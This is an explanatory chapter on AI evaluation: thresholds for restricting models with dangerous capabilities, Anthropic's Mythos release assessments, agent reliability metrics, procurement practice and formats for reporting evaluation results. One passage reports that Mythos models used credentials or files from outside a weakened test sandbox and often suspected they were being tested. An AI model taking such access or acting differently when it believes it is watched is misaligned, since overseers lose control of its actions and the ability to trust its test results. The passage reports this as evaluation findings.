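The 95% level is a convention, and the right level depends on what each mistake would cost. Let q be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has the dangerous ability. Restricting a harmless model costs F, and releasing a dangerous one without safeguards costs M. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × F, which is the same as

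q > F/(F + M)

If releasing a dangerous model and restricting a safe one are equally bad, the developer should restrict the model when q, the probability that it is dangerous, is above 50%. If releasing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as restricting a safe one, the cut-off falls to 5%, which roughly corresponds to a one-sided 95% bound.

In the example, if the developer had no strong expectation before the test, a score of 44% on 100 tasks means there is about an 11% chance that the model's real accuracy is 50% or more. With the same score on 400 tasks, the chance is 0.8%. If failing to restrict a model that accurate is 19 times as bad as restricting a less accurate one, the developer should restrict the model when the chance is above 5%, which is the case after the first test but not the second. If it is 199 times as bad, the cut-off is 0.5%, and the developer should restrict the model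 after either test. A company choosing a model to sort its internal email might consider the two possible mistakes about equally bad and take whichever model looks better.

Nobody can put an exact value on the harm from a biological attack, so the ratio is partly a matter of judgement. Writing the ratio down before the test at least makes it harder to relax the rule once the score is known.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is for AI that doubles the pace of the company's own AI progress. Mowshowitz cites an estimated acceleration of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 refits of the data, the estimate was 2 or more. If the probability is roughly 32%, the formula favours treating the threshold as crossed whenever a missed danger is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, and Mowshowitz objected.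 The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models.

### A developer's release decision

Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 is an example of a decision made when tests could no longer rule out an ability. Anthropic's safety framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic lists the results it would consider notable on its automated CB-1 tests.

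| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that get past suppliers' screening | All five criteria met for all 10 pathogens | All five met for 1 pathogen |

Anthropic writes that it is hard to say "with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does. Anthropic gives little weight to the third result, the only reassuring one. That test's automatic scoring may reject designs that would work and accept designs that wouldn't, so the company plans to drop the test.

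The opposite decision on CB-2 rests mainly on expert judgement. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of CB-2 because it has few new ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor calibration, and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Experts rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist, a score no expert has yet given any model. The biology experts' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

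That last fact is weaker evidence than it may seem, because even if one chemistry expert in five would give the model a 4, there would be a 51% chance that none of three did. Another exercise was less reassuring. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams had plant disease specialists, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the other three. The best team without a plant disease specialist beat one of the teams with them on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise in this case, although specialists still noticed technical details that the model missed.

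Anthropic's decision is defensible, since designing and producing a new weapon involves many more steps than planning a defence. But the decision has become harder. In June, Anthropic called the same decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For Mythos 5.2 in November, no plan from a similar exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, yet in 27 of 32 responses, participants said the task would have been impossible in the time available without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't cross CB-2, but he objects, as he did about the cyber rating, that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed its mind.

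A high score is not always conclusive. In a test of the ability to run online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and its targets were simulated people. Those objections are fair, but a test with these faults can't show that the model lacks the ability, so Anthropic needs other evidence to show that.

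Help Net Security reports that Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to confine them). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. These differences are too large to be due to chance. But Mythos 5.2 also suspected that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, based also on outside testing, internal transcripts and studies of the model's inner workings.

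### One success or every success

Different decisions also need different measures of success. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and its attempts are independent. The probability that it succeeds at least once in five attempts (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. The probability that it succeeds all five times (pass^5) is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

The chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds matters to someone who can recognise a success and discard the failures, such as a hacker or a mathematician with a proof checker. An airline whose AI agent issues refunds needs to know the chance that every attempt succeeds, because each customer gets one attempt and every mistake has consequences. For a 90% chance of five successes in a row, the agent must succeed 97.9% of the time.

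Agents with the same average score can differ on both figures. The two agents below both average 80% on 100 tasks. Agent A has an 80% chance of solving each task, while Agent B always solves the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 99.97% | 80% |
| Five successes in five attempts | 33% | 80% |
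| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

The last row shows outcome consistency, a measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. It is 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if each task succeeds half the time. (If a tester estimates p from only five runs, Agent A's figure averages about 0.49, because estimates from few runs tend to overstate consistency.) A company can have people do the 20 tasks that Agent B fails, but any task might fail with Agent A, so someone has to check them all.

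### How reliable agents are

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University borrowed their approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators do not accept good average performance as proof of safety. They reported on 14 models, twelve metrics and more than 500 benchmark runs in the university's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026). A later version of their paper covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 airline customer service tasks from tau-bench. The team left out tau-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

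| Aspect | How the team tested it | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Still low in the newest models; agents choose similar actions in each run but in a different order |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20% | Most agents cope with failed tools and new formats, but many do worse when the same request has different wording |
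| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were after each task | Confidence now matches average success better, but on GAIA it separates successes from failures no better than before |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules | Newer models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

The two findings on predictability are compatible. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence, its confidence matches its success rate but is useless for deciding which answers to check.

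The team's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The team excludes safety because good results on the other measures could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months the score rose only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

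The evidence shows that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee higher reliability, but it is much weaker as a measure of how reliable today's agents are. The team used two benchmarks with one harness for each, and 26 tasks is a very small sample. The newest models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since had several successors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability as further aspects of reliability for systems that have memory or act on the outside world.

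Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a trial to real work, with higher minimums if nobody will check its output. They think an agent with 90% accuracy and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. If such an agent handled 1,000 refunds a day, an employee who reviewed them all could catch most of the 100 errors, but without a reviewer all 100 would reach customers.

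### A company's choice of model

Companies have used public scores mainly to rule models out. For *More than Marketing*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy in the United States. In all three fields, a poor score was more likely to disqualify a model than a good one was to qualify it. Researchers often accepted a higher score as success in itself. People in product and policy work wanted to know whether a model was good enough for their purpose, and few thought they could learn this from a benchmark. One software developer said they had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark. An engineer compared scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person over time but not for comparing the health of two people.

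Later studies found much the same. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Some used leaderboards to narrow their choice of model, but none ran a full benchmark suite on their product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless". They relied more on users' feedback, experts in the field and "vibe checks", in which someone informally tries prompts and judges the answers by feel.

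Teams also collect results that they can't use to improve the product, a problem the study's title refers to. If a legal research tool gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in the prompt, the search that fetched the documents or the model. A thumbs-down from the user doesn't reveal which. A team that replaces the model when the search is at fault will spend money without fixing the problem. Testing each part separately, for example by giving the model the correct documents by hand, would help locate the fault.

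*The Trust Paradox* (2026) covers eight computer science researchers, seven of whom relied heavily on trying models themselves. One researcher trusted colleagues most, third-party companies less, and model developers least. Five of the eight chose models largely because of cost.

These studies are small and record what people say they do, which may differ from how they actually decide. But their findings agree closely, and the people studied have good reason to prefer their own tests, which use the right tasks. These informal tests are usually tiny, though. If one model succeeds on 80% of a company's tasks and another on 70%, and the company tries each on ten random tasks, the worse model will come out ahead about 22% of the time and tie about 18% of the time. Testing both models on the same saved tasks, and using more of them, would make the comparison considerably more reliable.

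*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) combines public results into separate ratings for different areas of business, for use by banks and similar firms. The rankings vary substantially between areas, and models with downloadable weights are competitive or ahead in several. If a candidate does well on IT management but badly on regulations and compliance, the firm can pay for a closer test of compliance alone. This is a sensible way to draw up a shortlist and cheaper than testing everything, but any contamination or harness effects in the public scores will also affect the ratings.

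### A government purchase

A government department also has to justify its choice to the public, and may be buying for many offices at once. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try chat, coding and document tools from different suppliers. By June 2026, more than 25 agencies were using it and another 16 were due to join by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*).

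In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with CAISI. GSA wants clearer and more consistent tests of AI systems before agencies use them. CAISI will select and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The two bodies also plan guidelines for assessing systems before use and tools for measuring their performance afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026).

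The agreement could save dozens of agencies from repeating the same basic tests, and CAISI's staff are better placed than most buyers to spot a misleading score. But NIST's announcement sets no minimum scores and doesn't require agencies to reject a model that does badly. One central test also can't fit every agency, since a tax office and a park service need different things. The tools that help agencies do their own measurements may therefore be the most useful part of the agreement.

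Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, interviewed 18 City of Amsterdam employees, from data scientists to policymakers, to work out what staff need from AI evaluations. Even technical staff found leaderboards hard to use and could not relate a raw score to their own work. They also said that, given raw scores, they would be tempted to pick the top-scoring model even if another was just as good in practice and better in other respects.

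The city therefore built an overview of more than 30 models, with ratings from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy and for honesty, defined as admitting ignorance. It also shows social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. No model was best on everything, and better answers generally cost more and used more energy. A single total score would have hidden a disagreement among staff about priorities. An advisory board rated inclusion highest, while the 429 users of the city's own chatbot who answered a survey cared much more about quality and accuracy.

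Ratings are easier to read than percentages, but they discard information. If the rating changed every 20 points, models scoring 79% and 81% would get different ratings, while models scoring 61% and 79% would get the same one. Linking each rating to its score and margin of error would let specialists check close cases without cluttering the page for other readers.

### Tests in real use

Even a well-chosen benchmark leaves out the people who will use the system. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) uses the term "decision-maker's dilemma" for the position of leaders who have abstract scores but little evidence of what AI does in their own organisations. A buyer can learn little from an 11% rate of made-up answers, for example, without knowing which questions the testers asked and whether users noticed the errors. A correct answer can also save no time if an employee has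 to spend half an hour checking it.

Schwartz and Waters propose a shared programme called FRAME (Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation), based at Virginia State University. In its testing sandbox, large panels of people use commercial AI systems remotely for realistic tasks and describe how they used, adapted or abandoned them. Its metrics hub then turns these records into regular indicators of how useful each system is, where it causes extra work and how well it handles problems. FRAME measures the differences between users that benchmarks are designed to remove.

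If users complete a task 80% of the time with one system and 70% with another, such a test would need about 290 people per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $30 a person, the participants alone would cost about $17,000 for one comparison on one task, and testing a new model would require new participants. Letting each person try both systems would reduce the number needed, but what people learn from the first system can affect how they use the second. FRAME would spread the cost among sponsors, so each organisation would pay less than it would for its own study.

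Comparing results is harder. A group of teachers in spring and a group of nurses in autumn may get different results from the same model, and the product's interface may have changed in between. Schwartz and Waters say FRAME will produce indicators that are comparable between sites, but they present a plan and do not yet report results. One way to make results comparable would be to randomly assign some participants in every round to the same older system and report how much better or worse the new one does. The sandbox also uses stand-in tasks where the real ones would be dangerous or confidential, so a hospital would still need a trial with its own staff.

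Expensive evaluations are easier to justify late in a decision than early. A buyer can use public scores to cut thirty models to five, a few hundred of its own saved tasks to cut five to two, and a trial with staff to choose between them. A developer assessing a dangerous ability should not eliminate models this way, because if a cheap test missed the ability, the developer would stop looking too soon.

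### Results that arrive after the decision

Tests with people also take time, and developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, so a six-month study of the older model would have ended after many customers had moved on. Samson and colleagues printed part of Amsterdam's overview in August 2026. The newest OpenAI model in that part is GPT-5, several versions behind the latest one then available. The criteria stay useful longer than the scores because the city can apply them to the next model.

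Developers sometimes test a model before it is finished to get results sooner. The experts who assessed Mythos 5.1 for biological risks generally used an earlier version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic considered that version representative, and the experts' findings were ready for the release. But the final model may be more capable, so the developer has to check that later training did not add the ability being tested for.

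Teams that build products have the same problem on a smaller scale. One participant in the study by van der Maden and colleagues described evaluators who come in late and can only tell their colleagues to rebuild a bad product. Another advised preparing the tests before writing the product's features.

Measurement is sometimes slow. Anthropic warns investors in the filing for its planned share sale, quoted by Mowshowitz, that it has in the past noticed a significant acceleration in its development only after it had happened. Its threshold for AI research therefore applies when it observes or expects a given acceleration. A developer that acts on a forecast is less likely to respond too late than one that waits for proof, but it risks a false alarm.

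Developers can use the same reasoning to set an earlier trigger for assessing any dangerous ability. If scores on a test rise by 4 points a month and a full assessment takes three months, a model line that scores 38% today may reach a 50% limit by the time the experts report. The developer should start the assessment at 38% or below and decide beforehand what happens if the report is late. The safer default is to keep the restrictions until the report arrives. After a late result, a company can still tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, and an agency can stop using the model. But nobody can recall copies of published weights, so the assessment has to be finished before the developer releases them.

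## Formats for documenting and sharing evaluation results

People who act on someone else's evaluation depend on what the testers wrote down. BetterBench, published by Stanford University researchers in 2024, lists 46 good practices for benchmark developers and rates 24 benchmarks against them. The practices cover matters such as construct validity and documentation. But even a good benchmark can produce scores that nobody can interpret, because each tester chooses the harness, settings and budget. Later formats therefore describe the individual test or the report on it.

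In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe a problem that formats for documenting evaluation results are meant to solve. They found two SWE-bench Verified scores, supposedly for the same model, that differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still did not know which score to cite. The two testers had used different harnesses, and the version label of one harness had since changed.

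### What a report has to contain

To rerun a test, another team needs the benchmark version, the list of items, the grader version, the harness, the system prompt, the tools, the stopping rule, the sampling settings and the number of trials. Moghadasi and Ghaderi add the date of the run, because a company can attach an existing model name to a new model without announcing it. For agent tasks, they also want a fingerprint computed from the container's contents, because the owner of a label such as "latest" can later attach it to different contents.

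A reader who only wants to interpret the score needs to know the test's purpose, its uncertainty and limitations, and any conflict of interest. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks testers to state all of these. Counts of each type of failure are also useful, since a model that ran out of time on 20 tasks may be much better than one that gave 20 wrong answers.

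To compare two results, a reader needs all of this for both, along with how much compute each one took. Two methods can reach the same accuracy while one uses a thousand times as many tokens. OpenAI's playbook and a draft guide that NIST held open for comment until 31 March 2026 also cover what testers should report.

### Reports on dangerous capabilities

The reports that developers publish with new models often contain the only public evidence that a model is safe to release. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for these reports, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons and has 28 criteria in six groups.

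| Group | Example of what the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | How many items there were, and who or what graded them |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, and which safeguards were on |
| Model performance | The average score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline | How well human experts did |
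| Interpretation | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

A report earns 1, 0.5 or 0 points on each criterion. For example, a report that includes one sample question with an answer earns half a point, and one that also explains whether the question is typical earns the full point. The information has to be in the report itself so that readers do not have to search for it. A developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

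McCaslin and colleagues also supply sample answers. In one, the developer decides before the test that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skills, and that a higher score would call for more tests. Because the rule is set in advance, readers can check the developer's interpretation of the result against it.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, which they had helped develop, to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The highest count for any single test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

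Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23. For 16 of these, at least one report fully or partly met the criterion, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. No report met the other seven. None gave a sample question or full details of elicitation, and none specified what result would have changed its conclusion about the model.

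Missing details can change what a score means. The o3 report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test with one correct option per question. The test's developers recommend a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct options, and on which o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress in an ability that matters for biological risk. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the rest, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

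These reports predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed. Anthropic's list of notable results for Mythos 5.1, for example, gives readers some of the information requested in STREAM. But one of the seven gaps remains. Mowshowitz complained that, for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had not said what result would have changed its mind.

*Eval Factsheets* (2025) offers a questionnaire for documenting any kind of evaluation, covering its context, scope, structure, method and alignment. The paper includes completed questionnaires for the image dataset ImageNet, the programming test HumanEval and MT-Bench, in which a language model judges the answers. These examples show that one form can describe very different tests, but not that other people would fill it in or that readers would understand the results better.

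### What benchmark papers leave out

Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, along with their code repositories. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five fields. The table shows the averages.

| Field | Eight agent benchmarks | Four older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the benchmark | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
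| Sampling and model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Overall** | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models or a fingerprint of the container. The missing costs explain much more of the gap between the two groups than the harness field, which applies only to agents. Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute part of the gap to that field, but this can't be right, because leaving it out lowers the agent average slightly, to 0.36.

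A single auditor did all the scoring, and some of it looks inconsistent. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both state that the model always picked its most probable token and made one attempt per task, and both omit the software that ran the open models. Yet SWE-bench got 0.5 for its settings and AgentBench got 1. Treating them alike would either raise SWE-bench's overall score from 0.20 to 0.30 or lower AgentBench's from 0.70 to 0.60. Twelve papers are also too few to represent the field, and a recent report that uses SWE-bench may describe its harness much better than the original paper did.

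In a larger audit with similar findings, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) examined 55 papers on systems built from language models. They found that 75% lacked controls on randomness, such as a fixed seed, and 61% lacked the record of intermediate steps that testers need to detect reward hacking.

### From written reports to shared data

Comparing thousands of evaluation results requires data that a computer can process. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) presents a common data format and a public repository for evaluation results. The results in the repository cover 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks and were originally reported in 31 different formats.

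Each record has up to five blocks:

1. The source, including whether the tester was the developer or an outsider.
2. The model, and the company or software that served it.
3. The settings, such as temperature and stopping rules.
4. The results, including the metric, its range and whether a higher score is better. A score of 0.31 would be good on a measure of toxic language and poor on a programming test.
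5. Optionally, a separate file with the prompt, answer and score for each item.

The optional file, which contains results for each item, is the most valuable part for comparing models closely. Readers can use it to run paired tests and compute clustered standard errors, which they cannot do with only a table of averages.

Converters translate the output of three widely used evaluation programs, HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect AI, so testers don't have to retype their results. Volunteers have written other converters for leaderboards. A validator then checks that the required fields are present and have the right type, but it cannot check whether the contents are true.

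*Every Eval Ever* keeps conflicting results and records the evaluation harness used for each, so readers can see why scores differ. For example, it stores two widely quoted MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because they came from different harnesses. It also accepts records with missing settings and leaves the gaps visible, since a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results.

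### Evaluation Cards

The repository, from the EvalEval Coalition, is meant for researchers who work with data. The coalition's Evaluation Cards turns the repository's records into pages that people can read. The coalition has more than 500 members who work on AI evaluation.

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) began *Evaluation Cards* with a systematic review of 52 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, that recommend ways to run or report AI evaluations. They selected these papers from 748 candidates, extracted 730 recommendations and sorted them into five stages: design, preparation, execution, later use and maintenance, and publication. They created data fields only for recommendations that published documents were likely to satisfy. A field for notes from a pilot run, for example, would nearly always be empty.

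Between February and April 2026, the team interviewed 12 people who run evaluations or use them in policy work. Nearly all the technical evaluators were concerned about whether they could rerun a test. All the policy participants wanted to know who reported a result, and they wanted clear conclusions because they had little time to study technical details. The team recruited participants through its own contacts, and most lived in North America, so other users may have different priorities.

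Each score in the system has a path with up to five levels. The example is a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 "on MATH".

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Benchmarks with a common origin or subject | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that someone publishes together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One set of items with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
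| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that the 0.994 covers only part of MATH-500. For the full benchmark, three organisations report GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The system also separates averages from their components. One record for GPT-4o contains five benchmark scores and their mean, and the system excludes the mean when averaging across benchmarks to avoid counting the same results twice.

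The system then computes four signals. The table gives the definitions from June 2026.

| Signal | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Flags a result if the temperature or output limit is missing; for agents, also the harness, the evaluation plan or the limits on the run | Ignores random seeds and hardware |
| Completeness | Gives the share of 28 documentation fields that have content | Does not measure the quality of the test |
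| Provenance | Shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and lists risks linked to the benchmark | Relies on testers to describe their own relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Flags scores that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, between setups or between organisations | Uses one threshold for every test and ignores chance |

Readers can choose between two modes. Research mode lists the missing settings by name and shows which settings differ between two scores. Summary mode, the default, gives the same warning in plain language, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also explains what each benchmark measures, its main weakness and its intended use. A guide from the EvalEval Coalition advises policy staff to treat a model's claims as hard to verify if its documentation percentage is low, and to cite the date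 of the data because the collection keeps changing.

### What the audit of public results found

Ghosh and colleagues applied the system to 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic field needed to rerun the test. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, no combination included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

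Developers' own results were less completely documented in the database than outsiders' results. For the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark that had results from both, the outsiders' entries had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in, and the developers' had none. Some developers may have published settings that nobody entered in the database, so the true gap could be smaller.

The median benchmark had content in only three of the 28 documentation fields (10.7%). Most of the documentation comes from summaries that another program generates, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a summary had content in 93% of the fields on average, compared with 11% for the others. The median therefore reflects the project's progress more than the quality of benchmark developers' documentation.

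For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so the public record has no score from another laboratory to check it against. For the remaining 1.8%, the audit gives two figures that seem to conflict: scores from different organisations differed by more than 5% of the range in 7.2% of the pairs, but in 51.9% of what the audit calls metric groups.

Ghosh and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it may arise because most pairs with several reporters had no scores the system could compare. There were about 900 such pairs, and 7.2% of them is about 65. There were only 181 metric groups, each containing several organisations' scores for one model on the same metric, and 94 of these groups exceeded the threshold. (One pair can include several groups, so 94 groups can fit into 65 pairs.) Even if every group came from a different pair, more than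 700 pairs would have no group, apparently because the system found no two scores on the same metric. HELM's metric for MMLU-Pro, for instance, is "COT correct", which the system keeps separate from ordinary accuracy.

The 7.2% figure is misleadingly low because it counts pairs without comparable scores as agreement. The 51.9% figure better shows how often organisations disagree when a comparison is possible, though 181 groups may not be typical of all evaluations.

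Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. The small model that Hochlehnert and colleagues ran repeatedly on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, so two runs with identical settings would differ by more than 5 points almost half the time. On GPQA Diamond, with the variation assumed earlier for a score of 80%, two runs would differ by that much less than 2% of the time. On a test with many thousands of questions, a 3-point gap could be far beyond chance and still not be flagged. A threshold based on each score's standard error would be better, but many records lack the information needed to calculate one.

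Other disagreements may arise because different models, benchmarks or metrics are treated as the same one. When the team checked samples of 200 names, its software had matched 98.3% of model names correctly, but only 77.4% of benchmark names and 86.7% of metric names. One organisation reports a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, and another reports 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so these scores may be for two different models listed under one name.

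The choice of basic fields is also questionable. The harness and the reasoning effort can matter far more than the temperature, yet under the June definition, a result on an ordinary question benchmark passed even if neither was reported. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* gives a newer, eight-item definition that adds the reasoning budget, the harness and its version, how the agent handles long records, the part of the test used and the number of attempts.

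By this definition, 78% of 134,652 results lack at least one item that applies to them, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*. Disagreement between organisations is 21%. Both the definition and the data have changed, so the fall from 96.5% to 78% doesn't show that reporting has improved. Under the new rule, if a tester doesn't record whether the model used reasoning, the system skips the question about the reasoning budget, so a tester can avoid that flag by omitting both.

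### One record filled in

Ghosh and colleagues present a real evaluation record for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on GPQA Diamond. The AI company Writer ran the test. The right-hand column below is invented and shows what a fuller record might add.

| Field | Printed record | A fuller record (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Writer, a third party | No financial ties to Moonshot AI |
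| Model | Kimi K2 Thinking, run with the program SGLang | Version of SGLang and fingerprint of the weights |
| Benchmark | GPQA Diamond, from a copy on Hugging Face | All 198 questions, with the version of the copy |
| Harness | wasp, version 0.3.0 | Full text of the prompt |
| Date | 18 April 2026 | The same |
| Temperature | Blank | 1.0 |
| Output limit | Blank | 64,000 tokens |
| Trials per question | Blank | 1 |
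| Score | 84.3% accuracy | 167 of 198 correct; 95% interval from 79% to 89% |
| Wrong answers | Blank | 26 wrong letters, 3 answers cut off, 2 with no readable letter |
| Cost | Blank | 3 million output tokens, $7.50 |

A reader cannot tell the number of trials from the printed score, because 167 correct answers out of 198 and 835 out of 990 give the same percentage. A reader of the fuller record could also see that cut-off and unreadable answers lowered the model's score by at most 2.5 points.

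This result is for GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, but the system attaches a description of the full GPQA, which has 448. A reader who used the larger number would calculate a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 2.6. Combining data from several sources saves work, but someone still has to check that the data match.

### The work of reporting

Safety teams often test a model just before its release, when they have little time to fill in forms. Ghosh and colleagues note that developers have rarely adopted forms that make them re-enter information. Their audit supports this, since the fields for a preregistered plan and for whether the benchmark is still maintained were empty for every benchmark. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, recommends measuring both how much work a report takes and how well readers understand it.

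Software can do much of this work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines each that make two open-source harnesses save a record at the end of every run. A leaderboard could require such a record with each submission and show any missing fields beside the score. Some companies already publish their settings. Chlebus reports in *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations* that NVIDIA has released complete test configurations with every model since Nemotron 3 Nano.

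A harness can't record why a tester chose a benchmark or what score would rule out a danger, so someone has to write that down. This need not take long. When McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers for STREAM, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. It makes sense to have the harness record every setting and to ask people only for the reasons.

### Complete records of bad tests

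A developer can fully document a test that has no value, such as one whose answers the model has memorised. A clear report of a badly flawed evaluation would get full marks under STREAM, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. Evaluation Cards has no structured field for contamination, though its developers plan to add one.

Developers might advertise a high documentation score as proof of a good evaluation. Ghosh and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and try to discourage it by giving no grades or pass marks. McCaslin and colleagues try to make it harder to give empty answers by asking specific questions. For example, they ask whether someone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than how the developer made the test.

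The reverse mistake is to treat poor documentation as proof of a bad test, when the testers may have worked carefully and left out the details. The EvalEval Coalition also distinguishes a result that someone could reproduce in principle from one that someone has reproduced. Complete records make both mistakes easier to find, but another team still has to look for them.

### What testers should keep secret

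Some details of an evaluation would be harmful to publish. ISED names three kinds: questions that contain dangerous knowledge, methods for getting past safeguards, and test items that could end up in training data. It recommends giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public would get a description of the test and its results, trusted government institutes could see sensitive material, and the developer would be told about the vulnerabilities it needs to fix.

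STREAM lets a developer black out the name of a virus and the laboratory steps in a sample question, since the reader can still see how difficult the question is. If even that is too risky, the developer can show the material to an independent body, which confirms in the report what it saw, and the developer loses no points for the omission. This works only if the outside body has enough time and expertise to check the material and readers trust its judgement.

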